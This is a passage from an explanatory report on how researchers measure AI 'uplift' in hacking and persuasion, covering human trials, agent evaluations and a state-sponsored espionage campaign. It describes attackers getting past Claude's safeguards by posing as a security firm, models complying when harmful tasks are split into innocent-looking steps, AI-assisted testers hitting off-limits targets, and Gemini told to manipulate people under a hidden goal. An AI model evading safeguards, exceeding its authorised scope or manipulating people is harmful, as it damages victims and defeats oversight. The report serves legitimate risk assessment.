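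A rough calculation shows why they were cautious. Suppose half the participants were novices, so that about 39 had AI and 39 did not, and around 30% of them finished. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 20 percentage points either way, so an uplift of 18 points would be compatible with anything from no effect to one of nearly 40 points. The 13-point gap in uplift between novices and technical participants would be even less certain, with a margin of error of about 29 points, because it compares two uncertain numbers. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve, if many of them could already finish the easiest chain.

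A result like this does not show that AI made no difference. Before drawing that conclusion, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers choose in advance the largest uplift they could safely ignore and then check whether the data rule out anything bigger. They also recommend trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

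The harder chains are a better test of whether AI has a large effect. If nearly everyone in both groups fails them, a 2025 chatbot did not turn many of these people into capable attackers within eight hours, though it may have helped them get further along the chain before they failed.

AI also seemed to save time for participants who completed a challenge. Novices finished 2.2 times as fast with AI as without, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not statistically significant either. The comparison leaves out everyone who failed, so the remaining participants in the two groups may not be similar. If AI helped some slower participants finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would lower the AI group's average speed, and the true saving would be larger than measured.

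### Onboarding and execution

AI helped RAND's novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, where AI helps with every task in the chain.

Onboarding, or help with the first step, can have a very different effect on the number of completed attacks than help at every step. If an attack has four steps and a novice has a 50% chance of getting through each, the chance of finishing is about 6%. If AI raises the chance to 80% at the first step alone, the chance of finishing rises to 10%. If AI raises it to 80% at every step, the chance of finishing is 41%. Onboarding matters more when the first step is the main obstacle, for instance when people who could manage the rest never begin because they find the subject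 too baffling.

Individual cases from smaller studies fit RAND's pattern and give some idea of what onboarding looks like. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes a participant in a 2026 contest who met an unfamiliar technical restriction. The AI named the kind of problem and suggested an approach, though it did not produce the flag. Without that help, an occasional player would probably have given up. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a case study of a beginner with no hacking experience, also found that AI lowered the barrier to entry by giving the learner a structured way into the subject.

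Knowing how to use AI may matter as much as knowing about security. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that people at a live competition with little hacking skill but a lot of AI skill achieved competitive scores, while people with moderate hacking skill who were new to AI solved few challenges. Less expert users tended to repeat their prompts in the hope of a better reply, which the paper calls "answer shopping". A trial that sorts people only by technical background will therefore group together people with very different levels of AI skill.

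The onboarding result may understate execution uplift. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the first step. After that, the AI group may include weaker people whom AI helped past the first step, while similar people without AI have already dropped out. Comparing the people who remain at later steps would then make AI look less useful than it was.

Onboarding uplift means defenders should expect more persistent attackers. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to keep patching known vulnerabilities. They also advise AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers, though a trial of willing volunteers can't show whether AI creates any.

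### Two other tests of chatbots and AI-written code

Meta had run a smaller human trial two years earlier, for the release of its Llama 3 models (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*). Meta recruited 62 of its employees, half of them experts in attacking systems and half technical staff without security expertise. Each person spent an hour on a hacking challenge without AI, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B.

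The novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with the model than without it, and took about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model and saved less than two minutes on each. One expert said that they and the model were equally bad at these exercises. None of these differences between working with and without the model was statistically significant, and no novice finished either challenge.

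Everyone in Meta's trial worked without AI for the first hour and with it for the second, so practice could exaggerate AI's benefit. Other problems made AI look less helpful. Some people were running late for meetings by the second hour, and some were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers because they thought the observers wanted to see the full output. Having half the participants start with AI would have removed much of the practice effect.

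In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied the least skilled attackers. "Script kiddie" is a mocking name for someone who attacks easy targets, typically with other people's code. The researchers built eight tasks that such a person might attempt, divided each into steps, and had experts check that the steps were feasible. They then tested code from ten models available in mid-2025, and most of the models produced functionally complete code.

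In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Those with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they did better on seven of the eight tasks. But when the researchers compared results within each task and combined the eight comparisons, the effect was no longer statistically significant. By that method, an attempt with AI code had an estimated 59% chance of going further than one without it (interval 46% to 72%), where 50% would mean no difference. Eight tasks are too few to predict with much confidence how AI would affect other tasks.

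The weaker performers gained most, as in the RAND trial. Among people who worked both with and without AI, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Part of this gain could be regression to the mean if the researchers identified the weaker performers by their results without AI. People who do badly on one attempt tend to do better on the next, whatever help they get.

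### When people direct an agent

The most recent trial gave participants much more powerful help. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They paired 40 people, matching them mainly by penetration-testing experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent. The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours to attack identical copies of a network, and earned points for each weakness they demonstrated. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

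| Measure | Without AI (20 people) | With AI (20 people) | AI alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Broke into the internal network | 3 people | 13 people | No |
| Attacked targets that were off limits | 2 people | 15 people | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be chance. For breaking into the internal network, uplift was 50 percentage points (65% with AI minus 15% without), or a ratio of 4.3. Some participants did very well without AI, though, including the one with the highest individual score, 158.

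This is strong evidence that an agent can help people attack a network, but weaker evidence about novices. All 40 participants got into the outer part of the network, so probably few of them were complete beginners. The group without AI may also have been working in an unfamiliar way. Yu and colleagues separately surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, and 159 had used AI tools for it in the past year. If the participants had similar habits, taking the tools away could have made the group without AI perform worse than it would have before its members started using them.

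It is less clear how much the humans contributed. Vaccaro and colleagues use "synergy" for cases where a person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. The agent working alone scored higher than the average assisted participant, so there was no synergy by average score. However, 13 of the 20 assisted participants reached the internal network, while the agent alone did not. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that people and AI achieve more together, but they ran the agent alone only once. Even if the agent had the same 65% chance of getting in as assisted participants, it would fail about one time in three.

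The AI group also took 505 actions against targets that were off limits, most of them by four people, compared with 8 in the other group. An unskilled attacker with an agent might harm systems they did not intend to attack. Uplift does not count this harm, because it measures only whether people succeed at what they set out to do.

Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on a 72-hour hacking contest in which 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. The advantage was largest among the lower-ranked teams. But the teams chose whether to use AI, and those that set up an agent may have been more committed from the start.

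### How refusals change the result

Half of RAND's participants with AI had a model refuse at least one query, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. RAND therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, and the uplift would probably have been higher without them.

Without refusals, the novices' gain of 18 points on the easiest chain might have been roughly 22 to 36 points. The lower figure assumes that refusals wiped out the entire benefit of AI for the one in five people who needed repeated follow-ups, and did not reduce it for anyone else. The higher figure assumes that everyone who met a refusal lost the entire benefit. Both assume that refusals affected novices as often as everyone else, and that the people affected would otherwise have gained as much as the rest. The true figure could well be nearer 22, since many people who met a refusal presumably got an answer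 in the end.

Refusals might also help explain the onboarding pattern. If models answered general questions at the start of a chain but refused more often as requests became more obviously related to an attack, they would help most with the first steps even if they were capable of helping with every step.

How often models refuse depends a good deal on the subject and on how people ask. In the computer-based biology study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information despite the safeguards. Che and colleagues found that models rarely refused a harmful task when it was split into innocent-looking steps, even though the same models identified the task as harmful when asked about it separately. An attacker who splits up a task this way might get more help than RAND's participants did.

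The other researchers mostly avoided the problem. Meta tested its model without safeguards, and Yu and colleagues chose their set-up partly because it would not keep interrupting authorised work. Testing with safeguards on shows how much the public product helps an ordinary user, whereas testing without them shows how much the model could help an attacker who gets round them, which a company needs to know when deciding how strong to make them. RAND's 18 points and Yu and colleagues' 50 are hard to compare, because the studies differed in their safeguards as well as in the AI, the tasks and the people.

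### What the trials leave out

Trials may not show how much AI helps real criminals, whose motives and resources differ from those of volunteers. Yu and colleagues paid each participant 1,000 yuan for completing the study, and Meta's volunteers had meetings to attend. A criminal may be willing to spend months on an attack, and can buy tools or ask more experienced friends for help. AI could matter less in practice than in a trial, because the criminal has other ways to get past an obstacle. It could also matter more, because a determined person has longer to learn how to get good answers from it.

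Practice targets are also easier than many real ones. Participants in a capture-the-flag exercise know there is a weakness to find, and RAND's targets had nobody defending them. A real company may notice intruders and shut them out, and a novice who follows AI advice clumsily may be easy to notice. Defenders can use AI too, so a trial that gives it only to attackers can't show whether successful attacks would become more common. Testing against active defenders would be more realistic, but Sperisen and colleagues point out that it costs much more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

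RAND's results apply to the chatbots of 2025. Sperisen and colleagues found that by April 2026, Claude Code with newer models could solve every challenge from the trial in under an hour, with little human guidance. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that in December 2026, two OpenAI models beat the UK AI Security Institute's most difficult practice network.

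## What does uplift measure when an AI agent does the hacking?

In RAND's June 2026 follow-up to its human trial, an AI agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Code with two newer Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only when a process froze. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that nearly everyone in the trial failed to complete.

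The test leaves some doubt about that conclusion because its models were newer than those in the trial and also worked as agents instead of chatbots, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Running the 2025 models inside Claude Code would have helped to separate the effects. The software around a model can matter a good deal, as the title of The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* suggests. Booz Allen had ranked models by what they managed to do inside a network.

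No novices took part in the follow-up either. RAND's researchers kept their expertise out of the prompts, but they could presumably tell when an attack had stalled. One model also saved time and money by building on another model's earlier work on the target, so starting fresh might have cost more. Still, at these prices a novice could afford many failed attempts.

### When the agent nearly always succeeds

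If an agent succeeds 95% of the time whoever runs it, the formula for uplift becomes:

uplift = 95% − p₀

A user who would succeed 2% of the time alone gains 93 percentage points, and one who would succeed 60% of the time gains 35. The agent does the same work for both and brings both to 95%, so the difference in uplift comes entirely from how often they would succeed without it. Differences in uplift mostly reflected the AI in biology, where p₀ was near zero for almost everyone, but here they reflect whom the researchers recruited. Two laboratories could test the same agent and publish very different figures if one recruited art students and the other recruited network engineers.

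The figure also barely changes when the agent improves. A successor that costs a tenth as much, or attacks a hundred companies at once, still gives the novice an uplift of 93 points if its success rate per target stays at 95%. An agent that never failed would raise the uplift by only 5 points.

Harder challenges solve this problem, but if no novice could complete a challenge alone, p₀ is zero and uplift equals the success rate with the agent. If the user also contributes nothing, researchers could get the same number by running the agent by itself. A human trial is most informative when the user's decisions affect whether the agent succeeds. That may have been true of the trial by Yu and colleagues, in which most people with an agent got further into the network than the agent did alone.

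### Costs and bottlenecks

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already proposed measuring the resources an attack requires. They distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous. They argue that the main danger is a collapse in the time, money or skill needed for previously demanding stages of an attack. For example, finding a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, can take an expert months.

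The researchers compare their method to the way statisticians measure inflation, except that evaluators would track the price of a basket of typical attacks instead of a basket of goods. To fill the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents, and chose seven kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. They then used incident timelines and experts' cost estimates to find the bottlenecks, meaning the stages that gave attackers the most trouble, and chose tests of whether a model could make those stages easier.

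An AI saves more labour when it speeds up the bottleneck in an attack. If an attack takes 300 hours of skilled work, with 20 spent scouting the target, 200 finding a flaw and 80 on everything else, an AI that does all the scouting saves less than 7% of the labour, while one that cuts the search for a flaw from 200 hours to 20 saves 60%. The two AIs might get similar scores on a general hacking test.

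At each bottleneck, evaluators would measure how long the AI takes compared with a person using ordinary tools, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues wanted to combine these measurements into a "cost differential score", but they published mainly success rates. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now long out of date, solved 11 of 50 challenges. It succeeded 40% of the time at tasks such as avoiding detection but only about 6% of the time at exploiting vulnerabilities, so a model like this would mostly help attackers who could already break in.

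Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, uses a simpler measure in Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*:

cost per success = cost of one attempt ÷ chance of success

An agent that costs $2 a run and succeeds one time in ten costs an average of $20 per break-in. One that costs $30 a run and succeeds 95% of the time costs about $32. An attacker who can retry freely would prefer the first agent, even though it gives a novice who succeeds 2% of the time an uplift of only 8 points, compared with 93 for the second. Irregular considers cost per break-in the right measure when attackers have many possible targets and can retry without consequences, and some of its own successful attacks cost less than $1. The measure omits the cost of building the agent, adapting it to a target and paying anyone who supervises it. It would also mislead if a failed attempt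 alerted the victim.

Speed can change even more than cost. Digital Today reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked out how a program functioned in a little over ten minutes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) thought the task might take an expert 12 hours, about 70 times as long. Attackers can also run many copies of an agent at once. Anthropic entered Claude in several hacking competitions, had different copies work on different challenges, and pointed out that adding agents is easier than finding more human experts.

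### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Until then, AI had been weak at long attacks. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 described agents that issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors without help.

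In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI tested the model on a practice network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, one of the two models that solved RAND's challenges, averaged 16. RAND's challenges could therefore no longer distinguish between two models that differed considerably on a longer attack.

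A newer version of Mythos Preview did better still a few weeks later. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had previously completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

These tests have no human user to uplift. AISI told the model what to attack and gave it a foothold in the network, and used human experts only to judge how long the work would take. AISI also estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the task would take an expert. In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate would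 multiply the horizon by nearly three and the faster one by nearly six. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

Time horizons also saturate. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text the model could process. Without that limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that performance rose steadily with each multiplication of the computing budget, with no sign of levelling off. A success rate therefore means little unless evaluators also state the computing budget.

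AISI's networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems where the attacker already has access.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence on finding flaws separately from the evidence on exploiting them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), most of which measure exploitation. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

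The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, and with a large enough budget, older models would probably have found many flaws too. In curl, a heavily checked open-source tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

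Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws may come mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. That could matter a good deal, because someone has to check each report. If each check takes an hour, experts spend ten hours per real flaw when one report in ten is real, but only two when half are. Attackers would save the same labour as defenders, and a test that only counted discoveries would not measure that saving.

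### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert opinion, but OpenAI published no scores at that point. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and on 1 September it concluded that the model met the threshold.

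The evidence OpenAI published in September included no comparison of people with and without Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company had retired the capture-the-flag test it used for the lower threshold, High, because recent models had saturated it. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that memory had inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days it had discovered during the test.

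OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a browser and the kernel, or core, of an operating system. Human advice would have spoiled the result, so OpenAI forbade the experts to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra, which could delegate work to as many as 64 other agents, built a working attack on the browser in 29 hours. That version of the browser turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The attack on the kernel took less than 12 hours.

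Irregular tested Astra independently. The figures below, from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, show how often each model succeeded. The FrontierCyber challenges use real software and hardware with no planted flaws.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
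| Long attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The difficulty labels are not very reliable predictions, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. The improvement is still clear, and OpenAI reports that Irregular put Astra's cost per success at about a third of its predecessor's. But Astra was hardly any better at evading detection, which would matter against a company that monitors its network.

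Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its protections in place. This is hard to reconcile with the Critical threshold, which a model can meet by producing working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's experts did see Astra defeat hardened software, but the system card describes only two such targets. The tests may also have allowed different amounts of time and computing. OpenAI's conclusion seems reasonable as a precaution, but it depends on a judgement about what counts as "hardened" and how many systems count as "many".

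OpenAI's threat analysis still includes a comparison with a world without the model, in a different form for each risk. For biology, OpenAI considers the "counterfactual uplift" to various kinds of attacker. For hacking, it considers whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort needed for scenarios such as a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system.

### Campaigns run largely by AI

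Real attackers began handing most of the work to AI before these models existed. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity, which it disclosed two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm doing defensive tests.

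Piscitello's *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign* describes how human operators assigned copies of Claude Code to successive phases of the attack, from scouting and finding flaws to stealing passwords and data. According to Anthropic, the attackers got into some major targets.

The uplift in success rate may have been small here, because a state-sponsored group probably had a fair chance of breaking into many of these organisations anyway. But using Claude saved the group labour. According to *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis of the case by the think tank IAPS, human operators normally spend hours or days on an attack's steps, and the slowest stages limit the pace of a whole campaign. If Claude really did 80 to 90% of the work, the same team could handle five to ten times as many targets.

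That multiplier is speculative, because a share of the operation isn't necessarily a share of the working hours. The estimate also comes from Anthropic, which could see what the group did with Claude but probably not what its members did elsewhere.

Anthropic has since tracked many more groups. Malpedia, an online catalogue of research on malicious software, lists 37 of them under the company's September 2026 report on misuse, but the list doesn't show how much of the work AI did for each group.

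### What still depends on the user

The GTG-1002 case also gives some reason to keep the user in the measurement. Anthropic's full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes autonomous operations "with human supervision", and its account of the attack begins with the choice of targets. Claude did not decide to spy on these organisations, and there would have been no campaign without people who wanted their secrets. It therefore still makes sense to ask how much more those people could do with Claude than without it.

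The user's skill can affect the result too. SC World reported on an experiment in which an agent worked for an hour and made about 500 tool calls, but missed a way in, which a human analyst found in around five minutes. The researchers concluded that it worked best for a human to direct and the AI to execute. Newer models need less direction than that agent did. But OpenAI's experts had to stop themselves from helping Astra, which they would have steered away from dead ends in ordinary research. An expert with Astra may therefore still achieve more than a novice with Astra, and if so, it is too simple to assume 95% for everyone.

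Access makes an even larger difference. OpenAI gives vetted defenders a less restricted version of Astra through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI reports that on tasks that involved writing code to prove a flaw was exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. So two people with equal skill and the same underlying model could have success rates almost 90 points apart. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use the most powerful cyber features. Anyone giving an uplift figure for Astra therefore has to specify the kind of account, and whether the attacker can steal a better one or get round the safeguards.

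Such restrictions don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 2025, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in AISI's cyber tests. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, but AISI cautions that this doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the later gains made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

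## Can uplift be measured for persuasion and influence operations?

Researchers can measure how persuasive an AI system is once someone is talking to it, and in written conversation the best systems are now more persuasive than expert humans. It is much harder to measure how much AI adds to an influence operation, an organised and usually covert campaign to change what a population believes or does. Such a campaign has to find people who will read its messages, whereas researchers pay participants to read them.

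In biology, researchers check what the would-be attacker has made. Persuasion changes other people's beliefs and behaviour, so researchers randomise the audience instead of the attacker. Some participants talk to an AI system, while others talk to a human, read a leaflet or get no persuasive message. Usually nobody plays the attacker, because the AI persuades participants itself, on the researchers' instructions.

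Harm is also harder to define. Charities, political parties and advertisers all persuade people legally. If a chatbot raised support for a policy by 10 points in an experiment, the measured effect would be the same whether a health ministry or a hostile intelligence service was using it.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind try to distinguish harmful from ordinary persuasion by how it works in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They count influence as manipulation if it bypasses a person's ability to reason, and as rational persuasion if it offers sound reasons that the person can weigh. They then check a model's messages for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. The list doesn't include fake identities, although covert campaigns commonly depend on them.

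### Effect, cost and reach

The number of people a campaign shifts depends on the effect of each message, the cost of each message and the number of people the campaign can reach. If each person gets one message:

people shifted = effect per message × people reached

The number of people reached is either the number of messages the budget can buy or the number of people the campaign can get to, whichever is smaller.

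Suppose a message shifts 2% of its readers whether a human or an AI writes it. AI cuts the cost from $1 to 1 cent, and the campaign has $10,000 to spend.

| | Messages the budget can buy | People reached | Readers shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 200 |
| AI, unlimited delivery | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| AI, only 10,000 people reachable | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 200 |

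Uplift per message is zero in both AI cases, since the effect stays at 2%. AI still makes the campaign a hundred times as effective if delivery is unlimited, but only saves it $9,900 if delivery is limited. In the limited case, better arguments would matter more than cheaper ones. If AI raised the effect from 2% to 3%, the campaign would shift 300 people instead of 200.

Persuasion experiments mostly measure the effect per message. Researchers can estimate the cost fairly easily, but they learn little about reach from people who have agreed to take part.

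### AI against human persuaders

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. Most then talked for nine minutes on average with an AI model instructed to change their minds, and rated the statements again. The average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

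The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, whether or not the claims were true. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. But the same instruction reduced the share of accurate claims made by one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to 62%, from 78% under other instructions.

A propagandist without AI could still write messages or hire people to write them, so comparing AI with no persuasion overstates uplift. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with people in 600 short online debates. Each of the 900 participants debated either another participant or GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. In half the debates, the opponent received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and politics.

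When GPT-4 had those details, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81% higher than in an ordinary debate between two people (95% interval 26% to 161%). Without the details, GPT-4's advantage over people was not statistically significant. The paper originally concluded that personalisation made GPT-4 more persuasive, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported a calculation error. The P value for the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal details was 0.07, not 0.04, so the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

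Personalisation may still help a little. In the *Science* experiments, it added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising the arguments added more than 1 point. This is somewhat reassuring about campaigns that tailor propaganda to each voter, but the experiments used only basic demographic and political details and participants' own explanations of their views.

GPT-4's human opponents were amateurs who had a few minutes to argue a side they had not chosen. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) instead recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues. They also tested professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the best performers in most groups. The table shows how far each group moved opinion on the 100-point scale, compared with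 a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they caused | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | Issues given a week ahead | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
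| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

If a campaigner hands the conversation to the AI, the uplift is the AI's lead over that person. The lead is 8.2 points over an ordinary person and 4.6 over an elite debater, so the measured uplift depends heavily on whom the researchers recruit, as it does with hacking agents. None of the groups had AI help during the conversation, so the experiments can't show whether a skilled person working with AI would do better than AI alone.

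The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held the AI to human length and speed. Without those limits, it averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. A campaign that relies on short posts might therefore be no more persuasive with AI than with a skilled writer, although it would still save money.

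The saving could be very large. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23. In a 2025 study by political scientists and statisticians at Yale, each chatbot conversation cost about 5 US cents in computing. The canvassers were well paid and a newer model might cost more to run, but the gap is too wide for either to change the conclusion.

### How long the effects last

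Persuasion measured in experiments often fades. In the *Science* experiments, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

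Uplift, measured as the difference between the AI and human effects, fell from 5.6 points to 1.5 over several months. The ratio of the two effects rose from 1.8 to nearly 5, but that ratio means little because the human effect was so close to zero by then. AI still had a larger effect than humans, but most of its initial effect had faded.

How much this fading matters depends on the campaign's aim. A government trying to change another country's attitudes over many years would have to keep talking to the same people. A campaign trying to win a vote might only need the effect to last until polling day.

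### Whether people act

People may change their opinion without acting on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, therefore tried to get people to sign real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They recruited 14,779 UK adults and counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and submitted the form. Compared with a neutral conversation, a conversation with AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

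The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the techniques raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from existing supporters.

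The evidence that opinion and action are unrelated is weaker than the evidence for the effect on signatures. The second experiment compared only eight strategies, and their effects on signing were fairly similar, so even a real relationship would have been hard to detect. Still, the finding suggests that a test of belief change could miss a model that is good at getting existing supporters to act.

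AI also raised more in donations than professional canvassers did. In the last of the experiments comparing AI with expert humans, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

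Google DeepMind's nine manipulation studies covered a wider range of decisions. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and asked them about public policy, investments or health supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. In half of these conversations, the model had explicit instructions to manipulate.

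Compared with the cards, AI made people more likely to agree to sign a petition and to stake bonus money on an investment plan. It did not significantly increase donations to a political cause, and in the health studies it changed some beliefs but not behaviour. The charities, investment funds and supplements were invented, and participants learned this at the end of the session, so the studies couldn't measure how long any change would have lasted.

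The health studies also show how much the baseline matters. The baseline cards, which were supposed to contain focus-group reviews, were unusually persuasive. They strengthened people's existing preferences more than the AI did when it wasn't instructed to manipulate them. So low measured uplift might mean only that the baseline material was persuasive.

Explicit instructions to manipulate raised the share of policy messages containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but in most comparisons they did not make the AI significantly more successful. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change in belief, possibly because the model used them more when someone was already resisting. A company therefore can't safely estimate how persuasive a model is by counting manipulative tactics in its output, although this would be much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people.

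### Getting people to listen

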